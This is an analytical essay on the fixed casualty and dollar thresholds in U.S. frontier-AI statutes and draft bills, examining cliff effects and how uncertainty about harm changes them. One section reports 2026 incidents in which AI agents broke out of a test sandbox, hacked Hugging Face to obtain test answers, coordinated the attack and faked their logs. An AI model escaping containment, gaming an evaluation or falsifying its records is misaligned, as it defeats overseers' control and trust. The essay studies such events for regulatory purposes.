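# Fixed severity thresholds in AI statutes: cliff effects, framing incentives and erosion

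## The figures in the statutes and what depends on them

Three American states have passed laws on the most powerful AI models since 2025, and each law depends on a definition of catastrophe that contains two numbers. Broadly, a risk is catastrophic if a model could help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. California adopted this definition first, New York and Illinois copied it, and a bill in Congress repeats it. Such numbers are severity thresholds, meaning that a harm must exceed a number of casualties (the casualty figure) or a sum of money (the dollar figure) before a legal consequence follows.

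A fixed threshold can create a cliff effect, where a very small difference in harm makes a large difference in legal duty. It may also create a framing incentive, where a developer gains by describing a harm so that it falls on the convenient side of the line. A dollar threshold that nobody adjusts erodes, because it covers different events as prices rise and the economy grows. How much these problems matter depends on what the laws attach to the figure.

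### Severity thresholds and coverage thresholds

The same laws also contain coverage thresholds, which determine which models and developers a law covers, whatever harm they might do. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has two. Under the first, a "foundation model" (an AI model with broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible tasks) becomes a "frontier model" if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". Under the second, a frontier developer whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties. New York and Illinois use the same two figures.

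A developer can check the coverage thresholds against last year's revenue and an estimate of training computation made before training starts, but for most purposes it applies the severity threshold to a forecast of casualties from an event that has not happened. Legislators have also treated the two kinds of threshold differently. The yearly review that California ordered applies to the coverage definitions but not to the severity figures.

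Large developers in California must also explain, in their own documents, the capability thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Each company chooses its own thresholds and may set several tiers, but they are all meant to detect a risk above the statutory figure.

### California's definition, clause by clause

A catastrophic risk must, first, be a "foreseeable and material risk". The Legislature defined neither adjective and set no minimum probability. Presumably a one-in-ten chance of 60 deaths would qualify and a one-in-a-billion chance would not, but a developer has to use its judgement for probabilities in between.

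The risk must come from the developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model. Deployment means making the model available to outsiders, so the other three terms cover models that never leave the company. The developer's activity must also "materially contribute" to the harm, which requires less than causing it. A terrorist who releases a pathogen is the chief cause of the resulting deaths, but a model that supplied the missing laboratory technique may have contributed materially to them.

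The casualty threshold is the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people. Deaths and serious injuries count equally, so 51 serious injuries and no deaths would be enough. The Act does not define serious injury.

The dollar figure is more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. Property can be tangible or intangible, so destroyed data or stolen digital assets could count as well as burnt buildings. A separate section excludes any loss in the value of equity. If a cyberattack did $200 million of damage to a company's systems and its shares then lost $5 billion in value, only the $200 million would count. The text does not settle whether business lost during an outage is damage to property. Either of the two figures is enough alone, and the definition does not provide for adding part of one to part of the other.

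All of the harm must arise from "a single incident", which the statute also leaves undefined. The July 2025 version of the bill was broader and covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025). An AI system that defrauded thousands of people of modest sums over a year would have fitted that wording fairly easily. To cover the same case under the final wording, someone would have to argue that a year of separate frauds was one incident.

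Size is still not sufficient, because the incident must involve the model in one of these kinds of conduct:

- giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, where the act is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
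- evading the control of its developer or user.

The July draft of the second item covered a model that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack. The final text requires the model to act without meaningful oversight, so this clause seems not to cover a criminal who closely directs a model through every stage of an intrusion, however much damage results.

Finally, the Act excludes three kinds of risk. The first exclusion covers information that a model outputs, if the public can already find substantially similar information from a source other than a foundation model. The second covers lawful activity of the federal government. The third covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

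Together, these conditions can exclude a very large harm from the definition for reasons unrelated to its size. Suppose a hospital chain uses a model to suggest drug doses under staff supervision, and a flaw in the model leads to serious injury for 300 patients. That number is far above the casualty threshold. But the case involves no weapon, no unsupervised crime and no escape from control, so the risk is not catastrophic under the statute.

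### The same figures in New York, Illinois and Congress

New York first enacted its RAISE Act in 2025 with its own definitions. In March 2026 the state repealed that text and replaced it with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which follows California's definition almost word for word, with the same figures, kinds of conduct and exclusions.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, whose enacted text sets the figures at more than 50 people or more than $1,000,000,000. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls its definition "virtually identical" to the other two in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois is the only state to require an annual independent audit, as Latham & Watkins note in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

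The federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill in Representative Jay Obernolte's name. The draft of July 22, 2026 keeps the figures but changes some of the wording around them. For instance, its weapons clause adds cyber weapons and replaces the test of whether the model's assistance was expert-level with a test of whether it was publicly available.

| Measure | Severity threshold | Consequences that depend on it | Deadline for reporting incidents | Effective date |
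|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Content of risk documents; some incident reports; some employee protections | 15 days | January 1, 2026 |
| New York | Same | Content of risk documents; some incident reports | 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois | Same | As in California, with a yearly audit of the risk documents | 72 hours | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
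| FRONTIER Act (draft) | Same | Content of risk documents; some incident reports; outside assessments; emergency orders; immunity for assessors | 72 hours | None yet; framework due one year after enactment at the earliest |

The House bill, in the last row, would attach a greater power to the same definition. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model, including purely internal use, on finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines that as a catastrophic risk that is present or impending, so the figures of 50 people and $1 billion would limit when the Secretary could use this power. The three state laws give no state official such a power.

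The bill would also make the largest developers hire a licensed outside verifier to judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. This test is graduated, but it applies only to risks that have already passed the severity threshold. If a catastrophic risk materializes, the verifier, but not the developer, would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over the loss.

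The two kinds of threshold are also easy to confuse in the draft, because it uses the sum of $1,000,000,000 for both. That amount of property damage makes a risk catastrophic. A developer must also have spent that amount on AI over 36 months, and have revenues above $50 million, to count as "large". The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the spending figure by regulation but would have no authority to change the damage figure.

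### Where the numbers came from

The first bill in this line was SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in 2024. It defined "critical harm" as mass casualties, without giving a number, or at least $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In the passages of his veto message that the Assembly committee reproduced a year later, he objected to the coverage threshold because it meant "focusing only on the most expensive and large-scale models" when smaller ones might be as dangerous. He did not object in those passages to the size of harm the bill addressed.

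New York's first RAISE Act set the threshold at 100 casualties or $1 billion, doubling the earlier dollar figure and specifying a number of casualties. In July 2025, Wiener's next bill, SB 53, used nearly the same threshold of more than 100 casualties or more than $1 billion. By the September 5 amendments, the casualty figure had fallen to 50, while the dollar figure was unchanged. California's Legislature passed that version, and New York, Illinois and the drafters in Congress then used the same figures.

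Legislators gave very little explanation for these figures. The only stated reason is in the committee's July analysis, which describes them as a "high threshold" that captures "only the most dire situations". That is a reason for choosing a high figure, but not for choosing 100 people rather than 40 or 500.

The committee did give a fuller argument for the definition as a whole. It drew on the expert group that Newsom convened after the veto, which advised lawmakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. But this argument supports the list of model conduct, not the death threshold. A search engine could not synthesize knowledge about pathogens into instructions, and that is true whether 20 people die or 2,000.

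There seems to be no stated reason for the cut from 100 people to 50. The same committee's *SB 53* analysis of September 11, 2025, presents the summer's main amendments as concessions to the bill's opponents. It lists lower penalties, no audits, a higher revenue threshold and fewer reportable incidents. It omits the halving of the casualty figure, which, unlike those changes, brought more risks under the law. It also drops the sentence about the most dire situations from the passage on the definition. The opening summaries of both analyses describe the threshold only in deaths ("more than 50 deaths" in September), although the bill also counted serious injuries.

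No formula seems to link the two figures. If the casualty and dollar thresholds mark about equally serious harms, the July bill equated one death or serious injury with $10 million in property damage ($1 billion divided by 100). The September bill doubled that to $20 million because only one of the two figures changed. This may have been deliberate, but more likely the figures are round numbers that a majority could accept. Most legal lines have similar origins, but defenders of these exact numbers cannot appeal to a calculation behind them, and four texts now rest on the same unexplained choice.

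### What depends on the figure

The three state laws are mainly about disclosure, and the figure in each is part of its disclosure rules. None forbids a developer to create a catastrophic risk, and none creates new liability if the harm occurs. All three leave duties under other law in place, so the ordinary rules on negligence or fraud apply in the same way to a harm of 5 casualties as to one of 500.

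California requires every large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a set of technical and organizational protocols, and to review it each year. Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. These duties do not depend on the severity threshold, so they apply even to a company that believes its models could never hurt anyone.

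The figure largely determines what the documents must cover. The Act defines the framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and most of its required contents refer back to that term: how the developer recognizes dangerous capabilities, what mitigations it applies, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it handles models that might circumvent oversight during internal use. The basic part of the transparency report covers details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, which don't depend on severity, but large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment for internal use, normally every three months. The ban on misleading statements about a model's risks, which is backed by civil penalties, likewise applies only to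 catastrophic risks.

A developer that foresees a material risk of an unsupervised cyberattack causing $3 billion in damage must address it in these documents. If the foreseen damage is $300 million, the developer may leave the risk out. This is in some tension with the Legislature's findings, which refer to developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". That phrase suggests duties that increase gradually with the size of the risk, but the reporting duties begin at a single threshold.

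The duty to report incidents depends only partly on the figure. California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" in the same four ways, and all frontier developers must report these incidents, including developers below the revenue threshold.

| Critical safety incident | Harm needed under the state laws | Does the severity threshold matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to, modification of or theft of model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) | One death or bodily injury | No |
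| Harm from the materialization of a catastrophic risk | More than 50 people or more than $1 billion, on the natural reading | Yes, directly |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | One death or bodily injury | No |
| A model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | None | Yes, indirectly: the deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk |

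Two of the categories have a very low bar. If thieves copy a model's weights and one person suffers a bodily injury as a result, even a minor one, the developer must report it. The laws therefore cover harms below 51 casualties when they result from theft of weights or loss of control. Coverage below that number is more limited for misuse by customers. If a model under its developer's full control gives a user expert help with a chemical weapon, and the weapon kills 12 people, only the second category could apply.

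Property damage alone does not satisfy either of the categories with the low threshold. The July 2025 version of the California bill counted loss of control that damaged property, and it made theft of weights reportable even without harm. The September amendments restricted both categories to cases involving death or bodily injury. The federal House bill would make unauthorized access to weights and loss of control reportable even if nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged, so the severity threshold would be irrelevant for those events.

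The figure also affects whistleblower protection in California. A frontier developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee", someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, for certain disclosures to the state Attorney General, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety "resulting from a catastrophic risk". The figure is part of the test only for the second ground. An engineer who reports a lawful but dangerous practice therefore has this protection if the practice could plausibly injure 60 people in one incident, but has to rely on some other law if it could injure only 30.

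Illinois has the same rule, but the state's general Whistleblower Act also protects any employee who discloses, in good faith, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whatever the number of potential casualties. The Illinois General Assembly kept that protection and extended it to violations of the new AI law, so an Illinois employee loses much less when a danger falls below the AI law's threshold. New York's amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so it gives employees no whistleblower protection, whether a danger is above or below the threshold.

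## Why a harm just under the figure can trigger no duty

California's whistleblower rule protects an engineer who warns of a lawful danger to 51 people, but not one who warns of the same danger to 50. The legal scholar Adam Kolber described the general pattern behind this cliff effect in *Smooth and Bumpy Laws* (2014). He calls a law smooth if a gradual change in the facts gradually changes the legal result, and bumpy if such a change makes a dramatic difference at some points and none at others. An income tax with marginal rates is smooth, since one more dollar of income adds some cents of tax, while a severity threshold is bumpy.

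A statute with a fixed threshold imposes extra duties *d* if a harm *h* is greater than the threshold *T*, and none if *h* is equal to or below *T*. The height of the cliff is therefore *d*, which depends on the duties the legislature chose and not on where it set *T*.

Under the same formula, California's Act adds no further duty as a risk grows beyond the line. An incident that kills 51 people and one that kills 5 million require the same report within 15 days, and the maximum penalty for failing to send it is $1 million in both cases. The penalty varies with "the severity of the violation" up to that cap. A developer must also alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, but this shorter deadline does not depend on scale either, since a risk to one person is enough to trigger it.

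### An attack that costs $990 million and one that costs $1.01 billion

Suppose a frontier model, acting without meaningful human oversight, attacks a group of payment companies and destroys data and equipment. Its developer has revenue above $500 million, nobody is hurt, and nobody has stolen the model's weights. In one version, the damage is $990 million. In the other, the model reaches one more company and the damage is $1.01 billion, about 2% higher. Assume the developer could foresee each total exactly, although a real forecast would be a range, which would make the cutoff less sharp. The California Legislature's Act then applies as follows.

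| Duty of the developer in California | $990 million | $1.01 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and review it yearly | Yes | Yes |
| Cover this attack in the framework's assessments and mitigations | No | Yes |
| Publish a basic transparency report with each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Add a summary of the assessment of this risk | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of this risk, if it comes from internal use | No | Yes |
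| Make no materially false statement about this risk | No | Yes |
| Make no materially false statement about following its own framework | Yes | Yes |
| Report the attack to the state within 15 days | No, unless the model also deceived its developer | Yes |
| Alert an authority within 24 hours | No | No, unless lives are at imminent risk |

The developer must still have the same documents, but its duties to say something about this attack change. The exception in the report row applies only if the deception also shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A $990 million attack would be good evidence of increased risk, because a model that can do that much damage can probably do slightly more. For the same reason, the developer could hardly leave billion-dollar attacks out of its next risk assessment.

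The threshold also affects whistleblower protection, though less directly. An attack that only destroys property may not endanger public health or safety at either amount, so an employee would probably have to rely on the protection for disclosing a violation of the Act. If the developer doesn't report the $1.01 billion attack, it violates the Act, and a member of its risk staff may disclose that violation. Not reporting the $990 million attack doesn't violate the Act, so the employee would have no violation to disclose.

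The financial cliff is small. When the harm reaches the threshold, the penalty for not reporting an incident rises from zero to at most $1 million, about a tenth of one percent of the damage. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty section mentions only large ones. The threshold matters more for whether the state learns of the attack from the company at all.

### The argument against a sharp line

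The case against treating the two attacks so differently has three premises:

1. Harm varies continuously, so for any harm above the figure there is another just below it that is almost identical.
2. Duties should track harm, so a small difference in harm should make at most a small difference in duty.
3. The figure marks no real difference, since nothing in the world changes when damage passes $1 billion.

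If all three are true, the jump in duties has no justification.

Few defenders of fixed figures would dispute that harm varies continuously. Age and driving speed do too, yet most people accept a voting age and a speed limit, so continuity alone is not enough reason to reject a threshold. Some duties are also all-or-nothing. A developer either sends a report or does not, although a legislature could vary the deadline or the amount of detail required.

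Most of the disagreement is over whether duties should depend on the harm in each case. Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a limit of 65 miles per hour, from standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow distinguished them by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas a court or agency decides much of what a standard requires afterwards. A rule takes more work to write, but it is then easier for people to learn their duties and for officials to apply them. Frederick Schauer argued in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) that a rule is a generalization and will fit some cases badly, but that it works as a rule only if people have to follow it in those cases too. He saw a benefit in this, because it limits the discretion of whoever applies the law.

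The same reasoning applies to AI statutes. If a developer had to disclose "severe" harms, it would have to guess whether the Attorney General considered a $400 million outage severe. A dollar figure removes the guesswork. It also prevents officials from calling a $20 million breach a catastrophe because they dislike the company, or overlooking a $3 billion one because they favor it.

The existing statutes get only part of this benefit, though. The figure is clear, but the rest of the definition is full of standards, such as "foreseeable", "material" and "single incident", so a developer may know exactly what $1 billion means and still not know whether a risk counts. Kaplow's argument from cost is also strongest for situations that recur often in similar form, like speeding. He thought a standard could be cheaper for conduct that is rare and varied, as catastrophes are. Still, developers apply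 the definition with every new model and, for internal use, normally every three months, which is frequent enough for a clear figure to save some effort.

The $1 billion figure marks no real difference between harms just above it and harms just below it. The usual answer is that the line has to be somewhere and that critics could say the same of any other line nearby. This is a fair reply to someone who would prefer $990 million, but it does not explain why the figure is $1 billion rather than $100 million, or justify the size of the jump in duties at the line.

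Kolber accepted that law must draw lines but denied that crossing one must have such startling effects. A tax table, for example, consists entirely of exact figures but has no cliff. A rule can therefore be clear without being abrupt, and someone could accept everything in Kaplow and Schauer and still prefer a rule whose duties increase in steps. The case for rules is a good answer to critics who would replace the figure with a word like "severe", but a weaker answer to critics who want more than one figure, because it supports only the objection that their rule would be more complicated.

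### Whether other law covers the smaller harms

Defenders can also reply that an AI statute need not deal with a $990 million attack because tort and criminal law, which the California Act leaves in place, already do.

Tort damages rise smoothly with the size of the harm. A court that found the developer negligent would award about 2% more for the larger attack. Tort law has a cliff too, but it depends on how good the developer's precautions were. Kolber used negligence as an example of bumpiness because a person who was slightly careless may owe millions while someone slightly more careful owes nothing. Tort law also leaves out some losses. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court rejected negligence claims by businesses that lost income because of a nearby leak but suffered no injury or property damage. A payment company with destroyed servers would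 therefore have a better claim than a shop that could not take payments for a week.

Criminal law is a poorer fit because computer-crime statutes generally require that a person knowingly or intentionally gained access without permission. A developer whose model did so unprompted may not have had that intent, and a prosecutor cannot charge the model.

Even where these laws apply, a lawsuit or prosecution can begin only after someone has traced the harm to the developer, whereas a reporting duty is a way to find that out. Neither tort nor criminal law makes a developer tell the state that its model was responsible, though another notification law might, such as one on breaches of personal data. The reply is therefore fairly strong on compensation but weak on disclosure, which is the main concern of the state AI laws.

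### A stress test on ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested whether reporting criteria catch the incidents they are meant to catch. They built a flowchart of eight criteria from existing AI rules and practice in fields such as public health and finance. An assessor first asks whether AI was a cause and whether an exclusion applies. Three events then go straight to the top level: help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of model weights, and loss of the developer's control. For other incidents, the assessor considers links to earlier incidents, severity on a five-level scale, spread across borders, irreversibility, and whether the event was a near miss. The outcome is "escalate" (the incident needs international coordination), "alert" (others should know) or "discard".

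The researchers ran ten incidents through the flowchart, noting where each would have triggered a response and on what evidence. They then varied details such as the number of countries affected to see when the outcome would change.

| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | State-sponsored espionage with Anthropic's Claude Code; mass sexual deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; deliberate seeding of chatbots' training data with disinformation |
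| Alert (2) | An exposed database at the agent platform Moltbook; a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer |
| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI role; military targeting; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The framework worked best on single, severe events such as the espionage campaign, and less well on harm that accumulates. Grok's users made about 6,700 images an hour at the peak, but one image might score only level 2 or 3. The case reached the top outcome only because the framework assesses related incidents together. The Moltbook database exposed 1.5 million access tokens but did little actual harm, so only the near-miss criterion applied.

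The researchers ran the incidents through their own framework and then compared its design with the statutes, so these outcomes are not a detection rate for California's law. They found that the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion give clear trigger points but leave a gap for moderate harm. Their example is a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm but stays below both figures.

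Their own scale had a similar problem, because a scale with five levels still has a cliff if all the consequences begin at one of them. Escalation on severity begins at level 4. The deepfakes and the psychological harm each scored 3 in several categories but never reached 4, yet the paper lists both as escalated on severity. The researchers acknowledge that other assessors might judge some cases differently, and the result here does seem to depend on judgment.

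The paper also overstates the scope of California's reporting duty. It describes theft of model weights as a critical safety incident if it leads to death, bodily injury or property damage. That wording comes from section 1107(c) of the Labor Code, in the Act's whistleblower chapter, which uses the term only to identify the employees it covers. The reporting duty is in the Business and Professions Code and has a narrower definition, under which the theft must result in death or bodily injury. If thieves used stolen weights to do $600 million of property damage and hurt nobody, the whistleblower chapter would cover an employee responsible for managing that risk, but the developer would have no duty to report the theft under this category.

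### The intrusions of summer 2026

Within months, AI agents broke into the systems of real companies, which directly tested the reporting duty. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own. Arnold and Llerena (2026) describe the incident in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, could carry out cyberattacks. Its researchers had turned off the filters that block such activity and put the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. The agents used an unknown software flaw to get out, then hacked Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test. KQED reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI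 connected the intrusion to its own testing.

The nonprofit evaluator METR published an investigation with more details in August. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and 700 had joined the attack. The agents had also faked parts of their activity logs.

Of the three state laws, only California's was in force. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. For three of the four kinds of critical safety incident, this is hard to dispute. Nobody is known to have taken model weights, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, even though the term sounds like a fair description of the event.

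The remaining category, deception by the model, requires no harm. In July, Arnold and Llerena checked the incident against each of its elements. They found it unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The behavior had arguably occurred outside "an evaluation designed to elicit" it, since OpenAI was testing hacking skill in a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena thought the hardest element to satisfy was that the incident must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, because the financial harm was limited and no one was injured.

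The faked logs, which became public after both this analysis and Snow's statement, considerably strengthen the case for deception. Whether the risk increased is also arguable. Hundreds of agents cooperated in an unsupervised attack on a real company, which is some evidence that a far larger attack has become more likely. OpenAI could answer that, by this reasoning, almost any gain in hacking skill would count as increasing the risk. Either way, the severity threshold still matters because it sets the size of the risk that must have increased.

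Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and none of these events triggered California's law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May in which agents had hijacked a German website. Mission Local reports that the law did not cover that incident either. The Associated Press's *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) includes Google among the companies with recent incidents.

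These cases are limited evidence of the cliff effect. The Hugging Face hack fell so far below the $1 billion threshold that halving the figure would not have made it reportable. It instead shows that, below the threshold, the law treats almost all harm to property as if it were zero. Arnold and Llerena object to this, arguing that the government learns little it would not already know if a duty to report begins only with mass harm. The deception category has a related fault, because a developer must establish that risk has increased before it has to supply information that would help others judge whether it has.

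The emergency office told Mission Local that the Act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The concern about volume is reasonable, but a duty to report escapes from a test environment would cover far fewer events.

Senator Scott Wiener believes that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the hack, and he is probably right. The version the Legislature passed required a report within 72 hours of an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, including through a model's autonomous behavior or a critical failure of controls. It still referred to a figure, but the duty to report could apply before anyone was hurt. OpenAI has also moved toward a trigger based on conduct. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company, which had lobbied against the 2025 Act, asked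 California in August to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for events such as breaking into computer systems. One expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could also hold back OpenAI's competitors.

In November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the hack under other law, blaming the intrusion on the company's lack of safeguards (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). He accuses OpenAI of making agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect" users (quoted in Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). So a harm far below the figure can lead to a state lawsuit, whether or not the state wins. But the public knew about the hack because Hugging Face and OpenAI had chosen to disclose it.

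### Anthropic's draft bill and the power to stop a model

Under the state laws, the difference between $990 million and $1.01 billion in harm mostly affects paperwork. Under a federal bill that Anthropic drafted and circulated to congressional offices, it would determine whether the government could use the bill's power to block a dangerous model. The draft, which *Politico* published on October 16, 2026, defines catastrophic risk with California's figures and largely in California's words. Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) quotes the wording.

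TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a procedure in which independent evaluators, whom the developer may pay, would assess its models and report any catastrophic risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing. Commerce would then have to take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to block the model. According to Novara Media, officials would also have to show that the threat was imminent and that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Secretary of Commerce could issue a blocking order directly.

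If a model threatened $990 million in damage and no lives, the judge could not grant an order under the draft, however certain and imminent the danger was. At $1.01 billion, the judge could grant one but might still refuse. TechSpot remarked that $999 million in damage and 49 deaths would apparently not be enough. The cliff effect is far larger than in the state laws because an order could halt a company's main product.

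Much of the criticism was about other parts of the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that the judge would give no deference to Commerce or the evaluators and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the requirements that the harm be imminent and that there be no alternative an "absurdly high bar". The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds.

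Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the figures in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that they came directly from California law, do not absolve companies of liability, and do not restrict the government's other tools. He also argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs a guard against abuse, which is Schauer's case for limiting official discretion.

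The defense based on California law is weak because California uses the figures to require disclosure, not to stop models. Arnold and Llerena had suggested in July that light duties can cover a wide range of harms, but that lawmakers should limit more demanding duties to narrow categories. On that view, a high figure is easier to justify for a shutdown than for a report, and the same number is probably wrong in at least one of the laws. The claim about other tools is also hard to reconcile with TechSpot's account that no other federal department, agency or office could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. However, Cimino said that the bill leaves national security authorities and export controls in place.

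Neely (2026), an adviser on AI governance in Sydney, gave a more qualified defense in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*. He wrote that a threshold for blocking a release does not imply that smaller harms are acceptable, and that a test a court can enforce is much more useful than voluntary principles. But he warned that companies that write their own rules tend to choose thresholds they can meet.

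Mowshowitz sees the figures as a compromise between people who wanted them lower and an industry that wanted them higher. He thinks the balance has shifted since the summer, because critics of a high threshold can now point to real cases such as Hugging Face. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft. Cimino promised new wording on the override of state law, but on the figures he said only that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

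## How uncertainty about the size of a harm changes the cliff

Comparing a $990 million attack with a $1.01 billion one requires knowing each total, and nobody knows the total before an attack. A developer has at most a range of possible losses and a rough probability for each. From these it can estimate the chance that the loss will exceed the threshold, which rises gradually as the likely losses grow. Uncertainty therefore makes the cliff less steep, but it raises the question of how large the chance must be before a duty applies.

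### Counted harm and forecast harm

The state laws apply the severity threshold to forecasts in safety frameworks and risk summaries, and to past events under the duty to report harm from a catastrophic risk. After an event, someone can in principle count the injured and add up the damage, so the cliff is sharp for counted harm.

Even the size of a past harm has to be estimated at first. The New York State Senate gave developers 72 hours from determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or from learning enough for a "reasonable belief" that one has. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test. Three days after a large cyberattack, some victims may not have found the damage, so a developer has to judge whether it reasonably believes that the total exceeds $1 billion. California gives developers 15 days from "discovering" the incident, and the copy of the Act in the online archive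 AGORA, *California SB 53* (2025), does not specify how sure they must be.

Another reason forecasts can matter after the event is that the duty covers harm from the "materialization" of a catastrophic risk, which must be foreseeable and material. On a literal reading, an incident that seriously injured 60 people would fall outside this category if nobody could have foreseen it. A regulator would probably resist that reading, but would then have to argue about what the developer should have predicted.

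### How a forecast softens the cliff

Suppose a developer describes the possible property damage from an attack with a lognormal distribution, which suits losses that are never negative and occasionally enormous. The distribution is defined by its median, which the loss is as likely to exceed as not, and its spread, σ (sigma). The logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, so a loss of more than twice the median is as likely as a loss of less than half of it. If σ is 1, about two-thirds of outcomes lie within a factor of 2.7 of the median. If σ is 0.1, the same share lies within about 10% of it.

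For a median *m* and a threshold *T*, the chance of exceeding the threshold is Φ(ln(*m*/*T*)/σ). Here ln is the natural logarithm, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. With *T* at $1 billion, the results are:

| Median forecast | Chance of exceeding $1 billion, wide spread (σ = 1) | Same chance, narrow spread (σ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 24% | Almost 0% |
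| $900 million | 46% | 15% |
| $990 million | 49.6% | 46% |
| $1.01 billion | 50.4% | 54% |
| $1.1 billion | 54% | 83% |
| $2 billion | 76% | Almost 100% |

Moving the median from $900 million to $1.1 billion raises the probability that the harm exceeds $1 billion by 8 percentage points with the wide spread and 68 with the narrow one. With the wide spread, the forecasts of $990 million and $1.01 billion give nearly the same probability. As σ approaches zero, the developer approaches perfect knowledge and the full cliff returns.

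The wide spread is probably more realistic. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A lognormal curve with a tenfold 90% interval has a σ of about 0.7. The damage from one future attack by a new model should be harder to predict than a yearly total for crimes that already happen.

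These percentages assume that the attack takes place. If the chance of an attack is 5%, the 46% and 54% fall to 2.3% and 2.7%.

### The missing probability

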